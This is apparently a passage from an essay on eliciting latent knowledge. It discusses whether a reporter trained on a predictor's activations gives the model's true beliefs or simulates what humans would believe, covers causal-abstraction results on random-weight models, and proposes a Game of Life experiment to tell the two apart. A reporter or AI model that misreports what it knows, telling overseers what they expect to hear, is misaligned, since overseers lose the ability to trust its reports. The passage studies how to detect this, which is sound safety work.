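Christiano and colleagues warn that a reporter can make up the structure people are looking for, but this risk applies mainly to complicated translations. If a single neuron represented the diamond, researchers could find it by hand or train a very simple reporter to read it. They might instead find a neuron for "a person thinks there is a diamond", but they might notice the mistake by looking at its connections to other neurons. The problem is hardest when the correct translation is more complicated than the predictor.

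Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a closely related result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They study causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. Researchers look for a map that matches each variable in the algorithm to part of the network's activations. They then replace that part with its value from a different input. If the map is correct, the network's output should change as the algorithm predicts.

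Under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm. One of these assumptions is that different inputs produce different activations. For example, an untrained network might produce different activations for every vault plan. A powerful map could identify the plan from those activations, then itself work out whether the diamond will be stolen. It would give the right answer even though the network had learned nothing about diamonds.

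Sutter and colleagues confirmed that this can happen in practice. They used flexible maps to test whether language models with random weights followed an algorithm for choosing which of two names correctly completes a sentence. Every swap had the effect that the algorithm predicted, although the models couldn't do the task.

Restricting the maps to linear functions avoids this result, but it may miss information that a network stores in a non-linear form, and there is evidence that some concepts are stored this way. Nobody has a principled rule for how much complexity to allow. Comparing networks with different amounts of training can still be informative, because Sutter and colleagues found that simpler maps were enough as the language models received more training. If a tool works on a trained network but fails on an untrained one, it must be using something the network learned.

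Even a linear map can read out the wrong concept. In the earlier example with three features, "the diamond is present" and "the camera shows a diamond" were equally simple to read and agreed on every label. Christiano and colleagues think researchers would need consistency checks and a way to judge whether an interpretation's concepts are invented. A full definition of these would be a plausible solution to ELK, usable either to train a reporter or to automate interpretability.

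### A test with a real mismatch

The correct answers concerned sums and cities in the quirky models, a word like "moon" in the activation-oracle tests, and knowledge of flaws in reward models in the audit. People already had names for all of these, and the target models had learned from human text, so the experiments tested whether a tool could find a human concept that the model probably represented. They did not test what a tool would do if the model predicted well without that concept.

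The Game of Life offers a way to test this, because experimenters can see every cell while its imaginary inhabitants see only the block counts. An experiment could work as follows:

1. Train a predictor from scratch to take the starting arrangement of cells and forecast the count in each block. Give it no text and no names for objects.
2. Write a program that plays the part of the inhabitants. It sees the counts and uses their rules of thumb about objects. Keep only those of its labels that later counts make certain, as when a group of five cells moves into the next block.
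3. Train a reader on the predictor's activations to answer whether a block contains a D, the inhabitants' name for a glider.
4. Test the reader on grids where another object strikes a group of five cells before a glider could have left the block. The inhabitants' rules can't determine whether the group was a glider or a stationary boat, but the experimenters can look at the cells.

A direct translator would answer yes for the gliders and no for the boats. With the probabilities from the earlier example, a human simulator would give both the gliders and the boats about an 80 per cent chance of being a D. The experimenters could therefore tell which kind of reporter they had trained, even though either kind would match all the training labels.

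Two controls would make a failure or a success easier to interpret. One is to train a reader on the true cell patterns, which would show whether the predictor's activations contain the answer and how complicated a function is needed to extract it. The other is to attach a reader to an untrained predictor, which would show whether the reader can compute the answer by itself from the starting cells.

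The experimenters would also have to check that there was a mismatch, because gliders are useful for forecasting and the predictor might develop a simple feature for them. To make the translation harder, they could repeat the test with larger objects, which take more information to describe cell by cell. A reader might translate correctly for a five-cell object but report the inhabitants' beliefs instead for one with hundreds of cells.

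Language models' training data describes gliders, so a test of an activation oracle would need a grid with different rules and objects that nobody has described. Success on a small grid wouldn't show that the oracle could interpret a superhuman predictor. But if it failed, researchers could retrain it with each of ARC's penalties and check every new answer against the grid's cells.
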